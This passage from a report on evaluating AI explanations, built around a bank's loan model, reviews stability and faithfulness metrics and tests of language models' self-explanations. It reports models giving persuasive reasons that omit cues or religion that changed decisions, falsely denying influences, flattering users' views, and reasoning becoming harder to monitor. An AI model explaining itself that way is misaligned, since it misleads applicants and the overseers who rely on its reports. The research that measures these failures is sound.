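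Albini and colleagues' argument is inconsistent. They set aside several faithfulness metrics, including infidelity, because these treat the model as a black box, but the naive and dialectical versions of descriptive accuracy do the same when applied to input features. Earlier researchers had also proposed similar tests. Altruist, a method by Mollas and others, checks whether the output moves in the direction that a feature's weight implies. Albini and colleagues distinguish it from their own work because it concerns users' expectations, but the dialectical version makes almost the same comparison, and they defend that version by appealing to what users expect.

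Formal work on internals before 2023 also included causal abstraction and Shapley Flow, a 2021 method that extends SHAP to the links of a causal model. Albini and colleagues note that Shapley Flow's weights measure flow through the whole model, not the influence of one variable on the next.

Researchers had already studied descriptive accuracy, sometimes formally. But they had done much less to compare explanations with a model's internal steps than with its outputs, as counts of published metrics show. Albini and colleagues only partly fill this gap, because just one of their three conditions concerns those steps.

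### Testing a bank's explanation

An assessor should first establish whether the bank's explanation describes what the decision depended on or how the model reached it. "Your debts were a main reason" usually describes what the decision depended on, and the assessor can test it by running the model. "The model placed you in a high-risk group because of your debts" also describes a step the model took, so the assessor needs access to that step to test it.

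If an explanation says that the model's output depends on certain features, the assessor can change those features, alone and in groups, to see whether the output changes. The assessor should then change features the explanation leaves out, because otherwise the bank could pass the test by naming no features at all.

If an explanation describes the steps a model takes, the bank should list the model's parts and what passes between them. The assessor can check each claimed link against this list and then follow the whole chain, because a change may affect an early step without affecting the decision. If the model is a neural network without readable steps, the assessor needs permission to alter its internal values. A bank that refuses can still show how decisions depend on an applicant's details, but it cannot expect an assessor to confirm its account of how the model works inside.

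## Testing stability, completeness, size and clarity

An accurate explanation of a model can still be unhelpful if it changes every time someone asks for it or hides the main reason among forty others. Checking for such faults usually takes little work, and an evaluator can start by running the explanation method again on the same applicant.

### Repeating the explanation

LIME works from randomly altered copies of an applicant's file, so two runs may produce different reasons for the same refusal. An applicant who asks twice and gets different reasons each time has no good grounds for believing either answer. It would also be unfair for two people with identical files to get different advice by chance.

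The usual measure of consistency is the overlap between the features listed in different runs. If the features are income, credit cards and debts in one run, and income, credit cards and missed payments in another, the runs share two of four distinct features, an overlap of 50%. Settings can affect explanations as much as chance does. Nauta and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fernando and others tested DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. DeepSHAP compares the real input with a reference input, such as a plain black image, and they tested how much the explanations depend on that reference.

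A developer can get a perfect stability score by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Every run then returns the same explanation, although a different seed might have produced another. The evaluator should therefore vary the seed and increase the number of altered copies of the input until the explanation stops changing from run to run.

### Two nearly identical applicants

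Continuity means that similar inputs get similar explanations. If a bank tells one applicant to cancel credit cards and tells a colleague with almost the same file to earn more, both may suspect that the reasons are arbitrary. They could also complain that the bank does not treat like cases alike. A common measure is

change ratio = ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where e(x) is the explanation for input x, x′ is a similar input, and the double bars stand for the size of a difference. A lower ratio means a more stable explanation.

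Suppose that two applicants each have three credit cards, one earns £30,000 and the other £30,500, and the model gives both a 30% risk of default. Incomes typically vary by about £10,000, so the evaluator counts the £500 difference as 0.05. Two explanation methods divide the risk above the average like this, in percentage points:

| Method | First applicant | Second applicant | Total change | Change ratio |
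|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Income 12, cards 8 | Income 12.1, cards 7.9 | 0.2 | 4 |
| B | Income 12, cards 8 | Income 7, cards 13 | 10 | 200 |

Method B is 50 times less stable. A ratio means little on its own because it depends on the units. With income in pounds, method B would score 10/500, or 0.02. Evaluators should only compare ratios calculated on the same data and scale.

A high ratio is not always a fault, because a faithful explanation may have to change when the model's output does. Nauta and colleagues cite advice from Nie and others to check first that the output stayed the same.

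A low ratio proves even less, because a bank that tells every applicant that their income was too low gets a perfect ratio of zero. Averaging over neighbours, as SmoothGrad does with noisy copies of an input, lowers the ratio more subtly, but the steadier explanation describes the neighbourhood more than the individual. A better test is to use the explanation for one applicant to predict the model's output for a slightly different one. An evaluator can make that prediction from LIME's weighted sum, but "your income was too low" gives them almost nothing to predict with.

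Counterfactuals also need to be checked for *connectedness*. A model may approve an odd combination of details that no past borrower had, because it never learned to reject it. Advice to aim for that combination describes the model accurately but may stop working after a small change. Laugel and others therefore require an unbroken path from the suggested change to a real case in the training data.

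### How many reasons to give

An explanation that omits a reason can mislead as badly as one that invents a reason, and the omitted reason may be the discriminatory one. But a complete account of a large model would be unreadable, so evaluators have to consider completeness and compactness together.

Suppose an attribution divides 30 percentage points of extra risk among six features as 12, 8, 5, 3, 1 and 1. The two largest account for 67% of the total, the three largest for 83% and the four largest for 93%. A fifth would add only 3 points of coverage, so giving three or four features as reasons is sensible here. These shares are meaningful only if the attribution is accurate, which the evaluator can check by changing the named features together and seeing whether that reverses the refusal.

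Some researchers measure a surrogate's completeness by comparing its accuracy with the model's. Nauta and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether the two make the same mistakes. If each is right about 90 of 100 borrowers but they are wrong about different people, they disagree about 20. The evaluator should compare their outputs directly. When an explanation is a set of rules, evaluators can also measure completeness by coverage, the share of cases to which at least one rule applies. A developer can raise coverage to 100% by adding a final rule, "refuse everyone else", but that rule doesn't explain why those applicants were refused.

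The easiest way for an explanation to look complete is to include everything. Nauta and colleagues give the example of an explanation that highlights a whole image. The highlighted area is enough to reproduce the model's output, but it doesn't show which parts mattered.

Compactness is simple to measure by counting the features or rules in an explanation, or the length of a path through a decision tree. For counterfactuals, researchers count the features that have to change or measure the size of the change. None of these measures shows how many reasons a reader can use. The data scientists interviewed by Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* typically looked at the top five to ten features. Most loan applicants could probably use fewer, but researchers would have to test that with applicants.

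A bank can also shorten its list by merging debts, missed payments and a court judgment into "credit history". The explanation then has one item instead of three, and an applicant with a mistake in one of those records can't tell which one to dispute. A better measure is the number of top-ranked features the evaluator has to remove before the model changes its decision, because vague wording doesn't lower it.

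### Why this outcome and not another

People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. A refused applicant may want to know why the bank did not approve the loan, or why it approved a neighbour with a similar income. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) call a comparison with an imagined event *counterfactual* and one with a real event *bifactual*. The comparison with the neighbour matters for fairness because complaints of discrimination often begin when people see someone else treated better.

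Feature attributions tend not to specify the comparison. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a model rates the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the explanation highlights "Mexican". One reader may think that replacing the word with "Indian" would have changed the rating, and another may think that "fish" would have. The highlight does not show which reader is right.

The usual tests of contrastivity compare explanations for different outputs. An image model's heat map for "dog" should differ from its map for "cat". Wagner and others also require an empty map for an object that is not in the picture. Another test trains a second model to predict the output from the explanation alone.

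These tests can be too easy to pass. With only two possible outcomes, an attribution for approval is often the attribution for refusal with the signs reversed, so the two differ as much as possible even though the second adds no information. A second model can also identify every refusal from the sentence "we refused because the risk was too high", which only restates the decision. An evaluator can avoid both problems by taking a real pair of applicants, one refused and one approved, and checking whether the decision reverses when the refused applicant is given the approved applicant's value for the feature named in the explanation.

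### When explanation methods disagree

An explanation may pass all these tests even though another well-regarded method explains the same decision differently. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies in technology and finance. Twenty-two (88%) almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found the methods disagreed. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

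Nearly all of them (24) thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Suppose that two methods give these top four features for a refusal, with a plus for features that favour refusal:

- Method A: income (+), cards (+), missed payments (+), debts (+)
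- Method B: income (+), cards (−), debts (+), postcode (+)

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features that both methods name | 3 / 4 = 75% |
| Rank agreement | Those that also have the same rank | 2 / 4 = 50% |
| Sign agreement | Those that also have the same sign | 2 / 4 = 50% |
| Signed rank agreement | Those with the same rank and sign | 1 / 4 = 25% |
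| Pairwise rank agreement for income, cards and debts | Pairs that both methods put in the same order | 3 / 3 = 100% |
| Rank correlation for income, cards and debts | Similarity of the two rankings, from −1 to 1 | 1 |

The two explanations agree completely by one measure and hardly at all by another. An applicant would care most about the signs, because one method shows the credit cards helping the application and the other shows them hurting it.

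Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four data sets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negative rank correlations for some defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed well when both worked with large regions of the image (a correlation of 0.90), but two methods that scored single pixels hardly agreed (0.001). Random sampling is unlikely to have caused the disagreement, because the researchers used either enough samples for the explanations to settle or far more than earlier work recommends.

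In a second study, 25 participants, about half from universities, saw pairs of explanations selected because they disagreed. When participants noticed a disagreement, they chose SHAP 66.7% of the times it was an option and one of the gradient methods only 7%. They often gave reasons unrelated to the case, such as a method's theory or how recent it was. About a third of the reasons were that an explanation matched intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility.

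The paper also reports that 86% of participants used ad hoc rules to resolve disagreements in their own work or did not know how to resolve them, but this figure covers only the 14 people who said they encountered any. Seven relied on personal preference, five had no clear answer, and two used a metric such as fidelity.

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the earlier formula that adds up missed payments and credit cards, the gradient ranks missed payments first because it measures how much one more of each would change the total. Multiplying the gradient by the applicant's own values ranks credit cards first because the product measures how much each now adds to the total. Krishna and colleagues summarise later work by Han and others, which found that the leading methods all approximate the model with a simple weighted sum near the input, but define "near" and "approximate"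 differently. The resulting recommendation is to decide what the explanation is for, and then choose the method that best serves that purpose.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, and lets the developer set how much. This could spare users some confusion, but two methods with the same flaw will also agree. Nauta and colleagues class agreement between methods as a test of coherence with expectations, not of correctness. An evaluator also cannot rely on a faithfulness metric alone to settle such disagreements, since *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* finds that these metrics disagree too.

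Having several methods to choose from also allows abuse. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) found that methods for generating counterfactuals disagree so much that a malicious user could include or exclude particular features at will. A bank could look through several true counterfactuals for a refusal and always send one that does not mention age. An auditor should therefore ask the bank to commit to a method before seeing the results, and should run other methods on the same refusals.

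### Criteria that need people

Automatic tests of plausibility compare an explanation with what experts have marked as relevant. For images, the score is often the overlap between the highlighted area and the outline of the object. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that trivial methods can do well on such tests, for example by always highlighting the centre of the picture, where photographers tend to put the subject. A true explanation can also score badly when the model relies on something other than the object. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, and a map that correctly highlighted the snow would get a low score. Users' plausibility ratings have the same weakness and also vary with the task and the rater's culture.

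To test whether an explanation fits a reader's needs, an evaluator has to know what the reader is trying to do. Pinto and Paquette designed a questionnaire about a neural network that detects when students exploit a learning program instead of learning. Participants see the patterns the network detects, predict how it will classify a student's actions, and then choose the one change that would reverse the classification. Pinto and Paquette concede that people could answer correctly by matching patterns, without understanding what the network is for. A teacher could get full marks and still not know how to help the student, so the evaluator should also observe teachers at work.

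Stated confidence can refer to the model's output or to the explanation. Either kind, if accurate, could help readers decide when to doubt the system. Nauta and colleagues describe one of the few tests of this accuracy, in which Schwab and Karlen checked whether their method's uncertainty about each feature matched the actual changes in output when they masked features. If accuracy is the only test, a method can do well by being vague. For example, "Income contributed between 0 and 30 points" may be true for every applicant but too broad to be useful. Even precise figures may not help, because people find probabilities hard to judge, so the evaluator also needs to test the figures with readers.

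Controllability is the reader's power to question or correct an explanation. In one of the few attempts to measure it, Chen and others counted how often topics that users cared about appeared in the explanation and unwanted ones disappeared. This measure may suit film recommendations, but at a bank, a system would score well if it stopped mentioning missed payments because the applicant did not want to hear about them. The applicant needs to be able to ask what would happen if the missed payments were a mistake, and to have the record corrected if they were. An evaluator can test this by planting errors in test files and counting those that participants find and get corrected.

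### Coherence as a working test

Jacovi and colleagues offer a single standard that could combine several of these criteria. They argue that the purpose of explanations is to let people generalise from one event and predict others. A person who hears an explanation forms a *mental model*, an idea of how the AI behaves. The explanation succeeds if this mental model is coherent, meaning that further observations of the AI do not contradict it.

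Nauta and colleagues use "coherence" differently, to mean agreement with what people already believe. An explanation that mentions snow is incoherent in their sense, but it can give a person a coherent mental model, because the person will then correctly expect the classifier to label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Jacovi and colleagues consider faithfulness useful but not necessary. They argue that an explanation simple enough to read is unlikely to be completely faithful, and that people accept explanations from each other without any guarantee of correctness. People can instead search for contradictions, and if a sufficient search finds none, the explanation is "correct enough". How much searching is sufficient depends on the stakes, and Jacovi and colleagues leave that to society or regulators. Someone who finds a contradiction can revise their mental model and test it again, so a contradiction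 is not a failure, and explanations should be interactive.

Suppose an applicant reads that having three credit cards led to the refusal, and concludes that cancelling one would help. The evaluator runs the model with two cards, and the model still refuses the application. The applicant asks for another comparison and learns that the model responds to the total credit limit, which cancelling an unused card with a low limit hardly changes. They revise their idea and predict the results for new cases, repeating this until their predictions are correct. Just highlighting "credit cards" would not have corrected the applicant's mistake.

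The main objection is that an explanation can convince people and still be false. Jacovi and Goldberg, who also worked on this paper, had warned of this two years earlier. Coherence in the new sense partly addresses this objection, because the person must predict what the model does and not just find the reasons sensible. But a search can miss contradictions. If a mental model is wrong for one applicant in 20, the chance of finding no error is 36% with 20 randomly chosen tests (0.95²⁰) and 5% with 60. Errors that affect a small group of applicants are the easiest to miss, so the evaluator should choose some test cases from each group.

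If the mental model predicts every output correctly but for the wrong reasons, more searching would not reveal the mistake. This could happen with the credit model that uses universities to estimate gender. Coherence is therefore a good test of whether someone can anticipate a model's decisions, but it cannot replace a test of the model's internal steps. An evaluator can test coherence by running the model hundreds of times, but an applicant usually sees one decision and has to trust that someone else did the searching.

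### Reporting the trade-offs

Completeness conflicts with brevity, and faithfulness can conflict with plausibility. Smoother explanations are more stable but reflect real differences between applicants less. Nauta and colleagues report a proposal by Herman to make the explanation correct and complete first, and only then adapt it to the reader. The developer can then compare the simplified version with the full one to see what was lost.

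Nauta and colleagues suggest presenting the results as a radar chart, which gives each property its own axis, or as a set of labels like those on consumer goods. Both show weaknesses that a single score would hide. Readers should not judge a radar chart by its overall shape, because the area inside the line changes with the order of the axes.

Dembinsky and colleagues note that few metrics have an agreed threshold for a good score, and recommend comparing explanations with naive or random ones. They also warn against judging an explanation method by a metric it optimises. For example, a method that searches for the smallest change to an applicant's file will score well on the size of the change.

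A report on a bank's explanations could look like this, with invented figures for a model with ten features and three reasons per refusal:

| Result | Bank's explanations | Same three reasons for everyone | Three random reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons that stay the same on a second run | 92% | 100% | 30% |
| Reasons shared by nearly identical applicants | 85% | 100% | 30% |
| Refusals reversed by changing all three reasons | 88% | 41% | 22% |
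| Readers' correct predictions for new cases (guessing gives 50%) | 71% | 52% | 50% |

The fixed reasons beat the bank's explanations in the first two rows, although readers who saw them predicted hardly better than chance.

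## Testing a language model's explanation of its own answer

A bank can ask a language model to decide on a loan application and give reasons. The applicant then receives a sentence such as "we refused the loan because your debts are high for your income". Such an explanation is easier to read than a feature attribution's list of weights, but harder to test.

Researchers designed most tests of faithfulness for explanations that take the form of weights, highlights or surrogate models. Dembinsky and colleagues identified 41 groups of metrics and found that only two had been used directly on explanations in natural language, though they think adapting others could raise the number to 17. One of those two checks whether similar inputs get similar explanations, and false explanations can pass that check. Their review's search ended in January 2025, and researchers have published several new tests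 since.

### Why the earlier tests transfer badly

A feature attribution identifies which features the tester should remove, but a written explanation can be ambiguous. "The applicant's finances look stretched" could refer to debts, income or both, so a person or another model has to decide which facts it cites. Whoever decides also has to distinguish the facts given as reasons from those only mentioned. For example, "The applicant, a nurse, has high debts" mentions the job but gives only the debts as a reason.

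Another difficulty is that the model writes its own explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that asking a model to explain itself can change its answers. A tester who adds "explain your decision" to the bank's prompt may therefore test different decisions from the ones the bank makes.

The explanation may come before or after the answer. Many models write out their reasoning first, and this text, called a *chain of thought*, can influence the answer. Lanham and others tested this in 2023 by deleting parts of the reasoning or inserting mistakes and checking whether the answer changed. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) calls this influence *causal faithfulness* and distinguishes it from *explanatory faithfulness*, which is whether the explanation reflects what drove the decision.

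A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer. For example, an applicant's religion might affect how a model describes their debts, and that description might then determine the decision, without the reasoning mentioning religion. If the explanation comes after the answer, editing the explanation cannot change the decision, so the tester can only check whether it reflects what drove that decision.

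Written reasoning may also become less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, November 2026) found that this ability improves closely in line with pretraining.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations. A model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, or change its answer when someone removes a comma, so a changed answer does not prove that the edited feature mattered. Removing the supposed reasons may also leave the answer unchanged because the model falls back on what it learned in training. For example, some models still predict the sentiment of a review after the tester removes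 every word that expresses it.

A tester can address the first two problems with better controls, such as running each prompt several times and comparing the effect of the edit of interest with that of an irrelevant edit, like an extra comma. The third problem is harder to solve in tests that delete words, which is one reason to change inputs in more realistic ways.

### Planting a cue

In 2023 Turpin and others introduced a test in which the researcher adds a cue that favours a particular answer, such as a bias in the prompt's worked examples. If the cue changes the model's answer, the researcher checks whether the explanation mentions the cue. Turpin and others found that models often gave convincing reasons for the new answer without mentioning the cue.

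Cheah and colleagues use a simpler cue, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". A bank could test its model by adding a loan officer's note, "I have a bad feeling about this one", to otherwise unchanged applications. If the model switches from approval to refusal and its explanation cites only the applicant's debts, the explanation has left out the note that changed the decision.

An omission of this kind is strong evidence against an explanation, but the test becomes less useful as models improve. Mayne and colleagues call this the *vanishing signal problem*. If a cue changes 300 of 1,000 answers, the researcher has 300 explanations to check. If it changes only five of a better model's answers, the researcher has almost nothing to measure, even though that model's explanations may be no more faithful. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement, in its 2025 documentation for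 Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

A model could also pass by mentioning everything in the prompt. The usual version of the test considers only cases where the cue changed the answer, so it does not penalise explanations for mentioning a cue that had no effect.

### Changing the input and following the explanation

A fairer score also counts the cases in which the change had no effect. Suppose that a tester adds a phrase to 100 loan applications. It changes the decision in 50 of them, and the explanations mention it as follows:

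| | Explanation mentions the phrase | Explanation does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase changed the decision | 40 | 10 |
| Phrase made no difference | 10 | 40 |

Siegel and others proposed measuring the correlation between the two, which they call Phi-CCT. With a, b, c and d for the four counts, read row by row, it is

(ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

The correlation here is (1,600 − 100) / 2,500 = 0.6. A model that mentioned every phrase would score 100% if the tester looked only at the first row, but Cheah and colleagues give it a correlation of zero because its mentions contain no information about which phrases mattered.

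Inserting random phrases can produce strange text, and a program that looks for the inserted word will miss a paraphrase. A tester can instead ask the model for a counterfactual and then run the model on it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tried this with ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from about one billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, made the smallest edit that it predicted would reverse its answer, and then classified the edited text. The texts were film reviews and pairs of sentences in which one might follow from the other.

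Larger models reversed their own answers more often. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points, after the researchers controlled for task, model family and prompt style. The larger models' edits also more often changed words that people had marked as evidence.

One prompt told the model to identify the key words before editing them. The edits became smaller and matched the human markings better, but they reversed the answer less often. An assessor who judged the explanations only by how well they matched the markings would therefore have chosen the less faithful ones.

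An edit that reverses the model's decision may not be the smallest one that would. A bank's model might generate an explanation that an income of £60,000 would have been enough, and a test might confirm this, even though £32,000 would also have been enough. Because such advice is true but discouraging, the tester should try incomes between the applicant's own and the suggested one.

### Predicting the model's other answers

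Mayne and colleagues use a test that still works when a model ignores planted cues. They ask whether reading an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with a similar input. The observer first sees the original question, the model's answer and the new question, and makes a prediction. The observer then predicts again with the explanation. If A₀ is the observer's accuracy without explanations and A₁ is the accuracy with them, the *normalized simulatability gain* is

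(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy that the explanations deliver. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30%. A gain of 100% means that every prediction was correct with the explanations, and a negative gain means that the explanations lowered accuracy.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven data sets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. Except for the moral dilemmas, which they handled separately, the two questions in a pair differed in at most two features. Both described real cases, which avoids the unnatural inputs that deletion tests produce. The observers were five language models, some of which were also among the 18.

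Explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. The normalized gain also varied by subject, averaging 42.8% across the models for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about driving. Those dilemmas include the case in which GPT-5.2 cited a principle that it broke when the men and women changed places.

Some explanations misled the observers. For GPT-5.2, 7.7% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction, compared with 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. A bank that sent applicants 10,000 explanations a year could send hundreds of misleading ones, and the applicants would not know they had been misled.

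Part of the shortfall arises because the models do not always answer consistently, and no explanation can predict a random change. To measure this, Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated the gain for an observer who always knew each model's most likely answer. This maximum gain was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while their explanations achieved about 35%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

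### Influences that explanations leave out

An explanation can improve predictions and still omit a discriminatory reason. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for such omissions in hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models from 2025.

In their method, a language model reads 30 of the applications and suggests features that might matter, such as gender or writing style, so the tester does not have to guess the biases in advance. For each feature, a model writes two versions of every application, which should differ only in that feature. The tested model then decides on both versions and gives its reasoning.

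Suppose 950 of 1,000 applicants get the same loan decision whether their application mentions a minority religion or the majority religion. Another 45 get the loan only with the minority religion, and five only with the majority religion. If religion had no effect, the 50 changed decisions would tend to split evenly, so a split of 45 to 5 shows that religion matters. Mentioning the minority religion instead of the majority one raises the approval rate by 4 percentage points. A language model then checks whether the reasoning in those 50 pairs cites religion. If it does so in no more than 30% of the pairs, Arcuschin and colleagues call the effect an *unverbalised bias*.

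They found a similar case in Claude Sonnet 4. Across 2,500 loan applications, adding a sentence that said the applicant belonged to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the two versions got different decisions. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

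Gender also influenced loan decisions, giving women an advantage of 1.5 to 2.8 points in five models. Good English gave an advantage of up to 4.8 points in three models, and a formal tone gave up to 4.4 points in two. A conventional audit for race and gender would have missed the effects of English and tone. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic influence, so someone still has to judge whether each one is unfair.

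The method can make mistakes. When the researchers told a model to secretly favour or penalise certain features, the search found 85% of these planted biases. It can find only features that the first language model suggests. The two versions may differ in more than the intended feature, although a quality check removed 42% of the candidates. If some decisions changed by chance, the explanations in those pairs were right not to cite religion.

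A more serious problem for fairness is that the method counts a denial as a mention. If a model writes that gender was "not a factor", the method treats gender as mentioned even if changing the gender changes the decision, so a false denial can pass. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed applicants' demographics far more than the other models and often called them irrelevant to a loan. This is partly why it had fewer unverbalised biases, so its result is not evidence that its decisions were fairer. An auditor should count false denials separately, since they mislead an applicant more than silence does.

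### Two metrics that disagree

Whether a self-explanation passes can depend on the choice of metric. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* applied two faithfulness metrics to explanations by four models. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the metrics gave opposite results in about half of all cases (36% to 54%, depending on the model), which is roughly how often two coin tosses would disagree.

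In one metric, the model rewrites its explanation to support a different answer, then answers the question again with the rewritten text. If it switches to the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. The other metric averages three scores: whether the explanation answers questions generated from it, whether the model follows a rewritten version, and whether the model recognises that it lacks information when important words are missing.

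Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers converted the second score into a pass or fail. The score has no natural threshold, so they counted an explanation as faithful if its score was in the top quarter for that model and data set. The same explanation could therefore pass or fail depending on how the others scored.

Both metrics also depend heavily on whether the model follows the text it is given. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant because of their postcode but gives their debts as the reason. A tester changes "the debts are high" to "the debts are low", and the model approves the loan. By the first metric, the false explanation is faithful. The test shows only that the model can use debts as a reason, not that it refused the applicant because of them.

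### Which claim each result supports

The favourable and sceptical findings mostly concern different claims. Mayne and colleagues show that self-explanations contain useful information on average, while Arcuschin and colleagues show that explanations can leave out influences that change a small share of decisions. Both can be true of the same model. If gender changes three decisions in 100, an observer who doesn't know this can still predict the other 97, so the omission barely lowers the average prediction score. A high average score is therefore weak evidence about whether the model discriminates.

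In the income data, Mayne and colleagues found that misleading explanations were more common after changes in education or occupation, but not after changes in sex, race or age. This suggests that the models were not generally hiding the use of protected characteristics in that task. It does not rule out that these characteristics have a small influence in another task, such as lending.

Researchers also disagree about whether a model has any special knowledge of its own decisions. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt it because a model keeps no record of how it reached an answer. Mayne and colleagues tested the idea by replacing each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The original explanations were better for all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations produced a gain of 35.9%,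 compared with 31.7% for explanations from other models.

Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another capable model could also supply, such as the usual medical reasons for suspecting heart disease. The small remaining advantage may reflect some access to the model's own decision process. But it could also arise without any memory of the particular decision, because a model that tends to give weight to age when it decides will also tend to mention age when it explains.

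The evidence differs for each claim that a reader might make:

| Claim about a self-explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It helps predict the model's other decisions | True on average for all 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested |
| It is reliable in each individual case | False, since 6% to 15% of explanations misled every observer |
| It names every influence on the decision | False in the cue tests and in the decisions that Arcuschin and colleagues studied |
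| It draws on knowledge that only the model has | Weak support from the comparison with other models' explanations |
| It describes the model's internal steps | Not tested, since these methods compare only inputs and outputs |

The last claim is about descriptive accuracy in the strict sense, so a tester would have to intervene inside the model to check it.

Of these results, Herrewijnen and colleagues' objections to faithfulness tests apply most strongly to those from tests that delete words. Mayne and colleagues avoid many of the problems by using real cases and measuring how much models vary between runs, though their main results still rely on one answer per question. Herrewijnen and colleagues exclude prediction tests from their critique because they say these tests rest on the same ideas of faithfulness and plausibility, so they largely don't address the strongest favourable evidence.

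### Training models to mention what influenced them

Developers can try to train models to mention influences that their explanations leave out. Cheah and colleagues did this with two eight-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They inserted either a random word or someone's opinion into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. During training, an explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or omitted one that had not, and 0 otherwise.

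For random words, the correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. The paper also reports 0.664 and 0.607 for opinions but gives the same two numbers for another training method, so they may contain a copying error.

That other method taught the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. They became fairly good at this, with correlations of 0.537 and 0.552 for random words. But when the models explained their decisions, they failed to mention these influences and often stated that the word had no effect, so a model that can detect an influence when asked may still leave it out of its explanation.

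The skill also transferred poorly between kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama reached a correlation of 0.178 for opinions, while Qwen showed no such transfer. Neither model improved on random words after training on opinions. A bank therefore cannot assume that a model trained to mention a loan officer's opinion will also mention an applicant's gender. The bank should test the model on influences that the developer did not use in training.

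The improvement may also be smaller than measured. Before training, Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions changed the model's answers, and they did not update these labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that the model's decisions may have moved towards the old labels, which would raise the score without making the explanations more honest. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence. This reduces false mentions but may leave the reader with less context.

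Later changes to a model can undo some of the benefit. Companies often compress models by storing their internal numbers less precisely, which is called *quantization*. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) compared six models with their compressed versions. On average, the explanations' faithfulness fell by up to 3.9%, and larger models lost less. The effect was sometimes much larger in particular settings, so a bank should test the version it uses.

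### Fluent explanations and reliance

People may rely on a self-explanation because it is well written, whether or not it is faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Palta and others and by Fan and others, in which people often found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. Ajwani and others call this *adversarial helpfulness*, because the explanation makes a wrong answer look right. Models also tend to produce text that agrees with their users' views, so an explanation may match what the reader already believes. A loan officer who suspects an applicant of overspending may get an explanation that supports that suspicion.

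Persuasiveness is not the same as reliance, and fewer experiments measure whether people act on the advice they get. Mishra and colleagues measured this in a used-car experiment in which people got advice from GPT-5.1. Written explanations led people to follow more of the advice, but the published rates imply that the share of followed advice that was right rose only from 77.7% to 78.2%.

Ratings of trust can't replace such experiments. Wang and colleagues asked 48 native English speakers to rate explanations for trustworthiness and coherence. Compression lowered the ratings by up to 8.5%, so the participants noticed some loss of quality. But they did not have to act on the explanations, and the study does not show that they could tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. Using a language model as the judge did not help, because its ratings correlated weakly or even negatively with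 the participants' ratings.

Readers' expertise probably matters too. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical terms may convince a patient while a doctor sees that the medical reasoning is wrong. However, the doctor is checking whether the reasoning is medically sound, not whether the model used it. A medically sound explanation can still omit that the model relied on the name of the hospital.

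Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. In their medical example, the model would present evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and the doctor would decide. This could reduce the harm from unfaithful explanations, but it would not help an applicant who wants to know why a bank's model has already refused a loan. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation. An applicant who pays off a debt because of one may apply again and still be refused.

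## Judging an explanation that the law requires

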